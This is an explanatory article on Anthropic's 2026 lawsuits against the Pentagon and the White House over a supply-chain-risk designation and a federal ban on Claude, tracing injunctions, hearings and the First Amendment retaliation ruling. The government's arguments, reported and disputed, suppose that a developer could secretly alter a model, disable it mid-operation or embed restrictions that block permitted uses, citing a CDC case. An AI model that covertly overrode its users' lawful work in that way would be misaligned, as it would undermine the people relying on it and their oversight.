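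Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's order on Monday 2 March and said his department was dropping Anthropic at the president's direction. The department had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the week. At the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also part of the department's network, told the company it was shutting down Claude. Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks to keep all the department's users from reaching Anthropic's tools.

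Government lawyers described these steps as "internal IT housekeeping," with agencies choosing among optional AI models. It would have been hard to object if an agency had dropped Claude on its own initiative, but many officials gave Trump's order as their reason, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no supply chain concern about Anthropic in the agencies' records from before 27 February. Some of the steps also went beyond choosing software. The State Department's instruction, for example, also covered other companies' contracts.

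Agencies complied unevenly with the ban. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access only "until further guidance." Lin did not find enough evidence that the department, NASA and three other agencies had made final decisions. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of action by the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve's board, the Executive Office of the President or the National Endowment for the Arts.

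### Lost business and frightened customers

More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt." Within days, some customers had ended contracts, prospective ones had pulled out of negotiations, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Neither designation applied to that work, which was not for the Pentagon, so the partner was presumably responding to Trump's order or to the risk of being associated with Anthropic.

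Before the dispute, Anthropic expected several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. That revenue had quadrupled between December and the end of January, and the company projected billions within five years. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, without an injunction, this business would shrink substantially or disappear.

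Anthropic also feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It estimated several billion dollars in lost revenue for 2026, far more than it had expected to earn from the public sector, so most of the loss would have had to come from private companies.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing serious harm. In response, the government cited news reports that the company's revenue grew in the spring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave those reports little weight, because by then it had suspended the posts and the Section 3252 designation. The full set of measures was in force for less than a month, so the estimates of what they would have cost over a year remain untested.

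Large law firms advised contractors to check their "Anthropic exposure now" and prepare alternatives. Wolff and colleagues, on behalf of the trade associations TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI, explained that removing Claude was harder than uninstalling a program because companies used it to write code for other products, test security and find vulnerabilities. Once code written with Claude was part of a product, companies could not cleanly remove it, and often could not tell which lines Claude had helped write. Some companies had found no workable substitute for certain tasks. Others expected a replacement to need at least six months of development and training to reach the same level of security.

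The associations said their members faced this work "with no clear guidance" on what the government required. Members did not know whether Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity was still coming or, if it was, whether it would cover Claude-written code in products already on sale to private customers. They also did not know whether a cloud company that worked for the military could still offer Claude, alongside dozens of other models, to customers with no government connection. Contracting officers were asking some members to begin complying within days or weeks, ahead of the official deadline. The associations, which were supporting Anthropic in court, gave no total for these costs. Small software developers described similar confusion in San Francisco, where they said they were unsure whether they could keep using Claude Code, or even open-source libraries that might contain code written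 by Claude.

The trade associations' members also feared that the government could treat them the same way, without prior "findings or process." Wolff and colleagues warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk if an agency could turn a disagreement over contract terms into a national security designation. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies argued to the San Francisco court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand the technology and how others might misuse it.

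## The first court orders and the hearings, March to July 2026

Anthropic filed its two suits on 9 March, five days after it received Hegseth's letters. In Washington it challenged the Section 4713 designation. In San Francisco, where Lin got the case, it challenged the presidential directive, the Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation. The complaint there made five claims, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later summarized them:

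1. The Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation violated the Administrative Procedure Act, because they were contrary to law and lacked a reasoned basis.
2. The government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and discriminating against its viewpoint.
3. Trump exceeded his powers when he issued the presidential directive.
4. The government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no hearing before it acted.
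5. The other agencies violated a separate part of the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions that the law does not authorize.

Anthropic wanted an immediate emergency order. Lin held a 21-minute conference the next day and chose a slightly slower procedure so that the government had time to respond and she had a fuller record. The government's response on 17 March included the Michael memorandum, which Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic replied with two sworn statements, partly about what it can and cannot do to Claude after delivery. Michael filed a further declaration on 24 March, hours before the hearing, but did not dispute Anthropic's technical account.

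### The injunction of 26 March

The hearing lasted 90 minutes, according to Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon's 'Orwellian notion'* (2026). When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced a contractor ban that had no legal effect, the government's lawyer said, "I don't know." He also knew of nothing to suggest that Anthropic could change its models without the Pentagon's consent. He said the Pentagon was auditing its systems to find out. By August the government had not claimed that the audit found anything.

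Two days later Lin granted a preliminary injunction. To get one, Anthropic had to show that it was likely to win the case and that, without the injunction, it was likely to suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. It also had to show that the balance of hardship and the public interest favored an injunction, which courts treat as one question when the government is the defendant. Lin had therefore predicted the outcome of most of the claims but had not yet decided them.

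Lin's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied most heavily on retaliation. The government had argued that it would not have taken these measures if Anthropic had accepted the any-lawful-use clause. Lin thought the right comparison was a case in which Anthropic refused the clause but kept quiet about it, and she concluded that the Pentagon would then presumably have just stopped using Claude. Her conclusion is hard to dispute for the ban covering every federal agency, but it is less obvious for the designation, because a Pentagon that distrusted Anthropic might also have wanted to keep it out of subcontracts.

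Lin also assumed, without deciding, that an American company could be an "adversary" under Section 3252, but found that the designation probably fell outside the statute anyway. The government's lawyer had pointed to Anthropic's "questioning" of how the military used Claude as a sign of subversion. Lin called it an "Orwellian notion" that a company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. She expected Anthropic to win on due process too. She suspected that the Pentagon had written its reasons to fit a decision Hegseth had already announced.

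As evidence of harm, Anthropic reported that three customers with government contracts had ended their agreements with it or had been instructed by the government to do so. Three deals worth more than $180 million in total had fallen through just before closing. Anthropic could not recover such losses from the government even if it won. Lin also counted the probable constitutional violations as irreparable harm, whether or not Anthropic had stopped speaking out.

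The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's three-page *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred 17 agencies, including the Pentagon, from carrying out the presidential directive. It also barred the Pentagon and Hegseth from enforcing Hegseth's own directive or the Section 3252 designation. Lin left out the Executive Office of the President for lack of evidence against it.

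The order put the government back where it had stood on 27 February. The Pentagon could still drop Claude and move to another supplier if it followed the ordinary rules. Lin also used this point to answer the government's main objection, that an injunction would leave a possible saboteur inside national security systems. The government wanted Anthropic to post a bond in case agencies had to spend money on AI they did not want. Lin set the bond at $100 because she was not requiring agencies to buy anything. She delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency ruling from a higher court.

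### The appeals court's refusal of 8 April

Anthropic asked the appeals court in Washington for a stay, which would have suspended the Section 4713 designation until the court decided whether it was lawful. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. They applied a test much like Lin's but did not predict who would win. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) describes the legal questions as "novel and difficult," with almost no precedent, and rests entirely on the balance of harms.

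The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but considered it mainly financial. Anthropic had not shown that it was speaking any less freely during the lawsuit. Amodei had publicly said that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and there was some evidence that the dispute had been good for business. Amodei had told staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the app store.

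The judges weighed this against the needs of a military at war. They thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. They were also reluctant to overrule the Pentagon on national security. They saw the choice as one between "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology in wartime.

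Parts of this reasoning are open to question. A stay would not necessarily have kept Claude in military use, because the Pentagon could still have ended its contracts in the ordinary way, although removing Anthropic from other companies' subcontracts might have taken longer. The judges also mentioned built-in safeguards that prevent uses Anthropic considers harmful. That description fits the commercial version of Claude better than Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block a request. To show how far relations had broken down, the judges said Amodei had publicly described Pentagon statements as "just straight up lies," but he wrote those words in a memorandum to employees, which a news site obtained and published.

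The judges did agree that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and put the case on a fast schedule, with a hearing on 19 May. They told both sides to address whether the court had the power to review the designation yet, and whether the Pentagon had taken any specific purchasing action under it. They also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

### What each order left in force

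The two orders dealt with different government actions, so they did not contradict each other. Lin had no power over the Section 4713 designation, and the appeals court was not reviewing her injunction. On 8 April, a writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, was still trying to work out how the two orders fitted together.

| Government action | Status after 8 April | Practical result |
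|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | Lin's injunction blocked it | Civilian agencies could use Claude |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Lin's injunction blocked it | Military contractors could use Claude in unrelated work |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin's injunction blocked it | The Pentagon could not use this law to exclude Anthropic |
| Section 4713 designation | In force | The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts and subcontracts |

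The injunction thus helped Anthropic considerably in its civilian and private business, but much less at the Pentagon, where Davies's second removal order, of 2 April, still applied. MeriTalk reported that acting Attorney General Todd Blanche declared a "resounding victory for military readiness" after the appeals court's decision. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon had authority over military operations, "not a tech company."

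On 2 April, the government appealed against the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Lin had allowed time for the government to seek an emergency ruling, but it did not ask for one, so the injunction took effect. The government may have seen little urgency because Section 4713 already let the Pentagon do most of what it wanted.

On 22 April the government asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold, arguing that the Washington case raised overlapping questions of law and fact and was already moving quickly. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 27 April and gave the government 21 days after the end of the Washington case to propose what should happen next, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin later said both sides had requested the pause. The injunction stayed in force, and Lin's case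 continued without waiting for either appeals court.

### The talks about Mythos

On 7 April, the day before the appeals court refused the stay, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss "opportunities for collaboration." Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive."

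News reports in the court file indicated that the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. If the reports were right, one part of the Pentagon was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was under orders to remove the company's older ones.

Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. A more charitable explanation is that officials might accept a risk in searching for software flaws that they would not accept in a weapons system, especially if no other model was as good. But the government never gave the court this or any other explanation.

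### The Washington hearing of 19 May

Kelly Dunbar argued for Anthropic and Sharon Swingle for the government. Law & Crime reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned Dunbar hard, while Henderson, attending remotely, mostly listened.

Katsas focused on how quickly AI changes. Anthropic's evidence was strongest on the models the Pentagon already had, which the company could not access. But the Pentagon would soon need new models, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today." Anthropic would train those models and could not prove in advance that they would contain nothing the military might object to. Its best answer was that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides whether to deploy it.

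Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Katsas doubted that judges could second-guess Hegseth's assessment of the risk. But every advanced AI model is a black box. If that were enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any of Anthropic's competitors, so the government also needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

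Judge Henderson said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department." The judges also asked whether the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic by less drastic means, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

The government had also changed its account of the danger. In March the Michael memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. The government had since dropped that argument, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceWar. Swingle said the real concern was the limits built into Claude. Dunbar complained, according to MeriTalk, that the Pentagon had switched from alleging manipulation after delivery to alleging manipulation before it. The newer theory, which Katsas and Rao accepted in September over Henderson's dissent,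 was harder for Anthropic to disprove.

### The San Francisco hearing of 30 July

In June both sides asked Lin for summary judgment, and she sent them five questions before the hearing. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covered the hearing live. Lin began by telling the government that its evidence was no stronger than in March and, if anything, weaker. She was troubled that the government seemed to claim it could punish a contractor for criticism by saying the criticism had destroyed its trust.

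Lin first asked about the *Pickering* framework, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case. The Constitution gives the government more room to restrict the speech of its own employees than that of other citizens, and the Supreme Court has extended this to some dealings with contractors. In these cases, courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. James Harlow, for the government, wanted Lin to use this test. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, said it did not fit because banning a company across the government was nothing like managing an employee.

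Lin tested the idea with an extreme case, asking whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Harlow said that *Pickering* would apply and that the government would have to show a legitimate interest. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never recognized a simple dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, but he would not answer yes or no because he did not want to rule out an argument in a future case. Lin was surprised that he could not say yes to what seemed an easy question.

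She then imagined the government canceling the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, saying it could no longer trust them. Harlow said the answer would depend on what facts the government could offer, and he insisted that Anthropic's case involved much more than a loss of trust. Mongan suggested that Harlow was being careful because the hypothetical might be the next real case. Lawyers often avoid conceding hypotheticals, but Harlow's answers hurt the government because they gave Lin no clear limit to its argument. In her August ruling, she cited the first exchange as a warning of where that argument could lead.

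Harlow was more persuasive about the technology. He said the military can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specifications, but it cannot inspect a large AI model that way. He added that each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction without saying so. When Lin asked whether a shipment of drones could also contain hidden software, Harlow answered that AI models were far larger and more opaque. He also cited the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of a restriction interfering with permitted work, though Lin pointed out that the case involved the commercial version of Claude.

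Lin pressed Harlow for specific facts that made Anthropic untrustworthy. He listed its refusal of the any-lawful-use clause, its disclosure of the negotiations, Amodei's hostile message to staff and an executive's question to a contractor about a military operation. Lin asked what the executive's question had been. Harlow said the details were unsuitable for the public record, but that the question was about whether the use of Claude was proper. Lin asked whether the executive might only have wanted to know if Claude was a good tool for the job. Harlow said the record ruled that out. In her August order, Lin found that the record did not show what the concern had been.

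Mongan argued that a real saboteur would accept whatever terms the Pentagon wanted and then tamper with the model in secret, not defend two restrictions in public. Harlow replied that the Pentagon had known Anthropic's views on safety for years and had kept working with it, so speech alone could not explain the designation. This was probably his best point on retaliation, although most of what Anthropic had said in those years was not public criticism of the Pentagon.

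Harlow had more trouble defending the presidential directive. Lin found nothing in the record from before Trump's post showing that Anthropic posed a threat, and she asked how she could know what Trump had seen. Harlow told her to judge the post on its face.

Lin also asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude since March. Harlow objected that the answer would involve confidential information and events outside the administrative record, and said he had no authority to discuss it. Mongan, speaking for Anthropic, agreed that the information was relevant, but said that the company valued its relationship with the government and mainly wanted a final judgment without delay. He offered to discuss the matter privately with the judge.

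Harlow expected the Pentagon to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, and said that several civilian agencies had only trial projects, which were due to end in August. Mongan said that most agencies were still working with Anthropic and that two had paused their contracts. He knew of none that had canceled a contract since the injunction.

Toward the end they discussed what should happen if Lin found the designation unlawful. Harlow asked her to send it back to the Pentagon for correction without canceling it in the meantime. He said the Pentagon would probably fix any procedural mistakes and reach the same decision. Mongan replied that the errors were too serious for that, and that he saw no lawful way for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic again.

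## The First Amendment finding: punishment for public criticism

Four weeks after the hearing, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing someone for protected speech, even by using a power they lawfully hold. The Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract because it preferred another model, but not to silence the company.

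The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the retaliation test that federal courts in the western states use. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in activity the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. If Anthropic showed this, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

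Because Lin was ruling without a trial, she also had to find that no reasonable factfinder could side with the government. That standard is hard to meet when the question is what officials were thinking, and judges often leave such questions for trial. Here, both sides had told her that the written record was enough.

### Speech in a contract negotiation

The government argued in its brief that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue." On this view, Anthropic was a supplier that had turned down a customer's terms, and it could not turn a commercial disagreement into a constitutional one by airing it in public. The argument has some merit, because agencies have disputes with thousands of suppliers, and most of those disputes interest only the parties involved.

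In reply, Lin relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), the Court ruled that public employees who do not join a union need not pay it fees. It reasoned partly that a union bargaining with the government over pay and benefits is also arguing about public spending, which is a matter of great public concern. In *Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun advocacy. The Court rejected the argument that targeting "business practices and relationships" put the regulator's actions outside the First Amendment.

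Lin concluded from *Janus* that people can speak on important public questions while negotiating a contract, and from *Vullo* that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business. She found that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's explanation of its refusal to sign a contract, given "privately and publicly," including its "practical and moral reasons" for the usage limits. She did not say that the refusal itself was speech, and neither decision makes it so. Amodei had explained the company's position to Hegseth in person and then discussed the meeting in public. The subject was how far the government should use AI for surveillance and war, which is hard to describe as a private commercial matter.

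The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. This part of the test is objective, so Anthropic did not have to show that it had spoken less. In April the appeals court in Washington had held against Anthropic the fact that it seemed to be speaking as freely as before, but that court was weighing the harm Anthropic would suffer while it waited for a decision. Lin considered the threat the measures posed to the company and the fears that other contractors and AI researchers had described to her.

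### The evidence of motive

Officials who punish a critic seldom put their reasons in writing, so courts usually have to infer the motive. Trump and Hegseth, however, had published their reasons on social media. Soon after the suit began, AEI, a conservative research institute, ran an article on how the two men's posts might help Anthropic's case. Lin relied on the posts of 27 February, particularly Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric."

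She found similar language in the Michael memorandum. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW," and gave this as a reason to distrust the company. He also cited "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO" and the company's use of the negotiations for public relations. The memorandum is stronger evidence than the posts because it was the Pentagon's formal explanation of the risk, and Michael presumably wrote it more carefully.

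Lin also considered that Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures the day after Amodei published his statement, before the Pentagon had begun its formal assessment of Anthropic. She thought that announcing a punishment on social media before making the required findings made little sense except as a way to make a public example of a critic.

Some of this evidence is less conclusive than Lin suggested. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Lin took this to mean through public pressure. She reasoned that the word didn't describe the private talks, because they had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. But Trump complained that Anthropic wanted to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service," which sounds more like an objection to the contract.

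The timing is also ambiguous. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and criticized them in the same statement, one day before a deadline Hegseth had already set. The posts would have followed closely whether the refusal or the criticism prompted them.

The memorandum was probably enough to show that speech was a substantial motive. At this stage, Anthropic did not have to show that it was the main or only one.

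### Criticism or refusal

The harder question was whether the government would have done the same to a company that refused the any-lawful-use clause but said nothing about it. Within days of the lawsuit, constitutional law professor Michael Dorf raised this question in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), published on Dorf on Law.

Dorf imagined a company that sells the National Park Service traps for catching wolves and coyotes alive, under a contract that allows their use only for relocating the animals. The service demands the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose. The company refuses because it suspects the service wants to kill the animals to benefit ranchers, and the government penalizes it. Dorf thought this would plainly be retaliation, but for conduct, because the company had declined to take part in something it thought wrong. The company might also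 speak publicly about its principles, but the refusal itself would not be speech. He noted that employers who objected to covering contraception in their health insurance had relied mainly on a religious freedom statute, not on freedom of speech.

Some of Anthropic's sympathizers described the dispute in terms that fit Dorf's analysis. A commentary in Lawfare called the government's actions retaliation "against a private actor for asserting its rights" under a contract. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that joined a brief supporting Anthropic's speech claim, traced the conflict to the Pentagon's growing frustration with Anthropic's "refusal to depart from" its policies. Even people who followed the case closely had difficulty separating Anthropic's public statements from its refusal to change its policies. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) said that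 Anthropic's claim depended on the government having punished it for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its positions.

Dorf allowed that Anthropic could still win by showing that officials also wanted to punish it for what it had said. He thought the insults in the two posts were "essentially admissions" of this. But he wrote this in March, before the government had given its full answer.

The government argued that if Anthropic had kept its refusal private, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk." It pointed out that Anthropic and Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused to drop its limits. It also argued that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if its real aim had been to punish speech.

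According to Parloff, Harlow added at the July hearing that the law allows officials to treat speech as evidence of intent. If a company is openly hostile to a customer, the customer may reasonably wonder how the company will behave when it next supplies software that nobody can fully inspect. On this account, the Pentagon used Anthropic's opinions to judge how far it could trust the company, rather than punishing the company for them.

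Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February also supports the government's case. He delivered it two days before Amodei publicly refused, and in the undisputed account of the meeting he did not ask the company to stop talking to the press. This suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, however much it had said in public.

By the summer, however, the government's lawyers were saying the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If so, its refusal of the ultimatum could hardly explain why the government imposed the measures.

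She was right that the government's positions were hard to reconcile. In March, it argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had agreed to the clause. But that concession does not settle the matter, because the Pentagon might have seen the refusal as a sign of Anthropic's attitude, and signing later would not necessarily have changed that view.

Lin next pointed out that the government had accepted the usage limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance and consistently praised its work. The government could reply that its policy changed on 9 January, when Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the any-lawful-use clause. That change explains why the Pentagon wanted a different contract, but not why officials began to see limits they had long accepted as a sign of sabotage.

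Lin then looked for any sign of distrust in the private negotiations. The government could cite only one email, in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust. She found that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon, not expressing doubts about Anthropic. Nobody in the record raised the question of Anthropic's trustworthiness, or a possible supply chain risk, until the press had reported on the talks.

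The government also cited Amodei's angry memo to his staff, but the news article that revealed it was dated 4 March, a day after Hegseth made the formal designation. Lin found nothing to suggest that the Pentagon knew about the memo when it acted.

Lin thought the continued talks supported Anthropic. She saw the government following two courses at once. Michael and Amodei were exchanging drafts by email until 4 March and seemed to expect an agreement. Meanwhile, as the press covered Anthropic's criticism, Hegseth threatened the company, and he and Trump then announced its punishment. If Anthropic's position in the private talks had made it dangerous, Michael would have had little reason to keep negotiating. Lin thought it plausible that the government "would have quietly made a deal" once it had punished the company in public.

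Another possible explanation for the two courses, which Lin did not discuss, is that Hegseth used the designation as leverage. On this account, he threatened it to get the clause, carried out the threat when Anthropic refused, and let Michael continue the talks in case the pressure worked. Lawfare's commentary came close to this view when it said the government hoped to intimidate other AI companies into "a more accommodating posture." Under Dorf's analysis, such coercion over contract terms would not necessarily violate the First Amendment.

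The government could not easily have argued that the designation was a bargaining tactic, because Section 3252 allows a designation only to reduce a supply chain risk. Making that argument would have helped the government against the First Amendment claim, but it would have meant conceding the statutory claim. A bargaining motive also doesn't explain why Michael listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among his reasons.

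As in March, Lin's finding is stronger for the presidential directive than for the designation. She read the Michael memorandum as resting "principally" on Anthropic's public conduct, but Michael listed four reasons for the rising risk: the company's insistence on its terms, its supposed demand to approve operations, its behavior in the press and its question about a military operation. A reader could reasonably conclude that the first reason mattered most. But the government had to prove that it would have designated the company for that reason alone, and it produced no document from before the public dispute in which anyone had treated Anthropic's insistence on its terms as a security risk.

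### Arguments the court did not decide

After finding retaliation, Lin did not rule on Anthropic's other First Amendment theories. Anthropic had argued that the government discriminated against it based on the content and viewpoint of its speech. Courts treat viewpoint discrimination as especially serious because the government is taking sides in a debate. Anthropic had also argued that the government retaliated against it for petitioning, which the First Amendment protects separately from speech. Anthropic could return to these theories if a higher court rejected the retaliation finding.

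Anthropic left out an argument that would have avoided the problem of separating its refusal from its criticism. In *303 Creative* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she disagreed with. Dorf suggested that Anthropic might have a similar claim, because language models are "in a sense built out of expression" in a way that animal traps are not. If making Claude is a form of speech, refusing to make a version without limits might also be protected, whether or not the company had criticized anyone.

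Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, noted that both sides in *303 Creative* agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court never had to decide what counts as expression. A court would have to decide whether an AI model does. Harlow told Lin that the Pentagon had never asked for a special model and only wanted to use the existing one without outside restrictions. If that is right, the government was not asking Anthropic to create anything it objected to, which would also have weakened the argument.

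### The *Pickering* balancing test

As a fallback, the government argued that it should win under the *Pickering* framework even if it had acted because of Anthropic's speech. At the hearing, Harlow had urged Lin to apply that framework.

The framework comes from the case of an Illinois teacher whose school board fired him for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and sided with him. In *Umbehr* (1996), the Court applied the same approach to a Kansas trash hauler who said he had lost his county contract for criticizing the county's board.

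Lin held that this framework did not apply to Anthropic. The earlier cases involved governments that had ended a contract, refused to award one or stopped using a business. Trump had permanently barred Anthropic from working with any agency, and Hegseth had told private companies not to deal with it even in work unrelated to the government. She considered these actions to be uses of the government's power over the public rather than decisions by a customer.

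She also thought the government wanted to send a message to other companies. Officials make a public example of someone to influence others, in this case probably other AI developers and defense contractors. An employer keeping order in its own workplace has no such purpose.

At the hearing, Harlow had objected that "sovereign" was imprecise, since everything a government does is sovereign in some sense. He thought the proper question was whether the government was acting as a regulator. But he accepted that the framework would be hard to apply to a government action with no connection to a government contract, and much of Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic had no such connection. It was hard for him to argue otherwise because the government had already disowned that ban.

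The designation is harder to classify because by itself it excluded Anthropic from purchases for certain military systems, which looks much more like a decision about whom to hire. Lin avoided the problem by judging all three actions together, and wrote that the government had conceded she must. Harlow seems to have conceded less in Parloff's live account, where he complained of a tendency to "lump all the defendants together" and stressed that the president and the secretary had different powers. A higher court that considered the designation separately might well apply *Pickering* to it.

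Lin therefore also applied the balancing test and reached the same result. The test requires a matter of public concern, and the government argued that a disagreement over a "single contract" was not one. Lin answered that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, and that its attempt to reach the general public counted in its favor.

The government then had to show that its legitimate interests outweighed Anthropic's right to speak. It relied on much the same reasons for distrust that Harlow gave at the hearing. It argued that without trust, the Pentagon saw a "substantial risk" that Anthropic would interfere with military operations, and that it had a compelling interest in preventing that.

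Lin accepted that national security is important but found that the measures went far beyond the risk. Banning Claude at agencies with no security role, or banning private companies from using it in their own businesses, would not protect a weapons system. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere with the military or planned to, and the technical claims in the Michael memorandum had turned out to be wrong.

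She also thought officials had not acted as if they believed in the danger, and cited Hegseth's threat of compulsion, Michael's email of 4 March and the talks about Mythos. The government had to justify its actions but gave her no evidence to explain the inconsistency.

### Deference on national security

Judges usually hesitate to overrule officials on national security, because officials know more about the threats and are responsible for dealing with them. Lin agreed that she owed the government deference. But she quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role," and added that courts cannot defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

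In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful methods, and relied heavily on the government's judgment of the danger. The case supports Lin's view that judges must still reach their own conclusions, but it also shows how much weight they may give to officials' predictions.

Lin answered that officials had given her very little to defer to. They had made a prediction about Anthropic but had not connected it to anything the company had done that suggested sabotage. She repeated her worry from the hearing that officials could excuse punishing any critic by claiming to have lost trust in them.

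Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of vital AI keeps control over lawful military uses. He agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review," and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer wrote for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists him among the lawyers in the Washington case.

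His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do. It is a weaker justification for the ban at civilian agencies. It is a stronger argument against her treatment of the designation, because the Pentagon might reasonably worry that a supplier's restrictions could reach its systems through another company's product. In September the appeals court in Washington, which was considering the Section 4713 designation, found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit.

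Groups from across the political spectrum supported Anthropic's speech claim. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) was a joint filing by two civil liberties groups, the Cato Institute, a technology industry group and an association of First Amendment lawyers. These groups had sided with Anthropic before the ruling, so their later approval of it is not independent evidence that Lin was right.

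### The union case and a possible appeal

An appeal from Lin's ruling would go to the Ninth Circuit, which had recently rejected a retaliation claim against the same administration. In *Am. Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Trump* (2026), six unions representing about 800,000 federal workers challenged Trump's March 2025 executive order ending collective bargaining at many agencies on national security grounds. The unions said Trump was punishing them for suing and criticizing his administration.

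They had some evidence for this. In a fact sheet issued with the order, the White House complained that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda" and said Trump would support unions "who work with him." A trial judge temporarily blocked the order, but the Ninth Circuit canceled that injunction in February 2026 and issued an amended opinion in June.

The three appeals judges used the same retaliation test as Lin. They assumed the unions could satisfy its first stage, but found that Trump would have issued the order anyway. The order itself contained no hostile language, and a federal statute allowed him to exempt agencies from collective bargaining for security reasons. Most of the fact sheet described how bargaining hindered security work, for example by making it harder to remove poor performers. The judges said the law did not require them to read it "in the worst possible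 light."

Lin wrote that Anthropic's case "bears no resemblance" to the unions' case. The unions had relied on a few hostile remarks in a document accompanying a neutral order, whereas Trump and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the directives themselves. She considered retaliation their main purpose and found no legitimate security reason for such broad measures.

These are real differences, particularly for the presidential directive. Unlike in the union case, Trump cited no statute in his post about Anthropic and made no finding about security at the agencies it covered.

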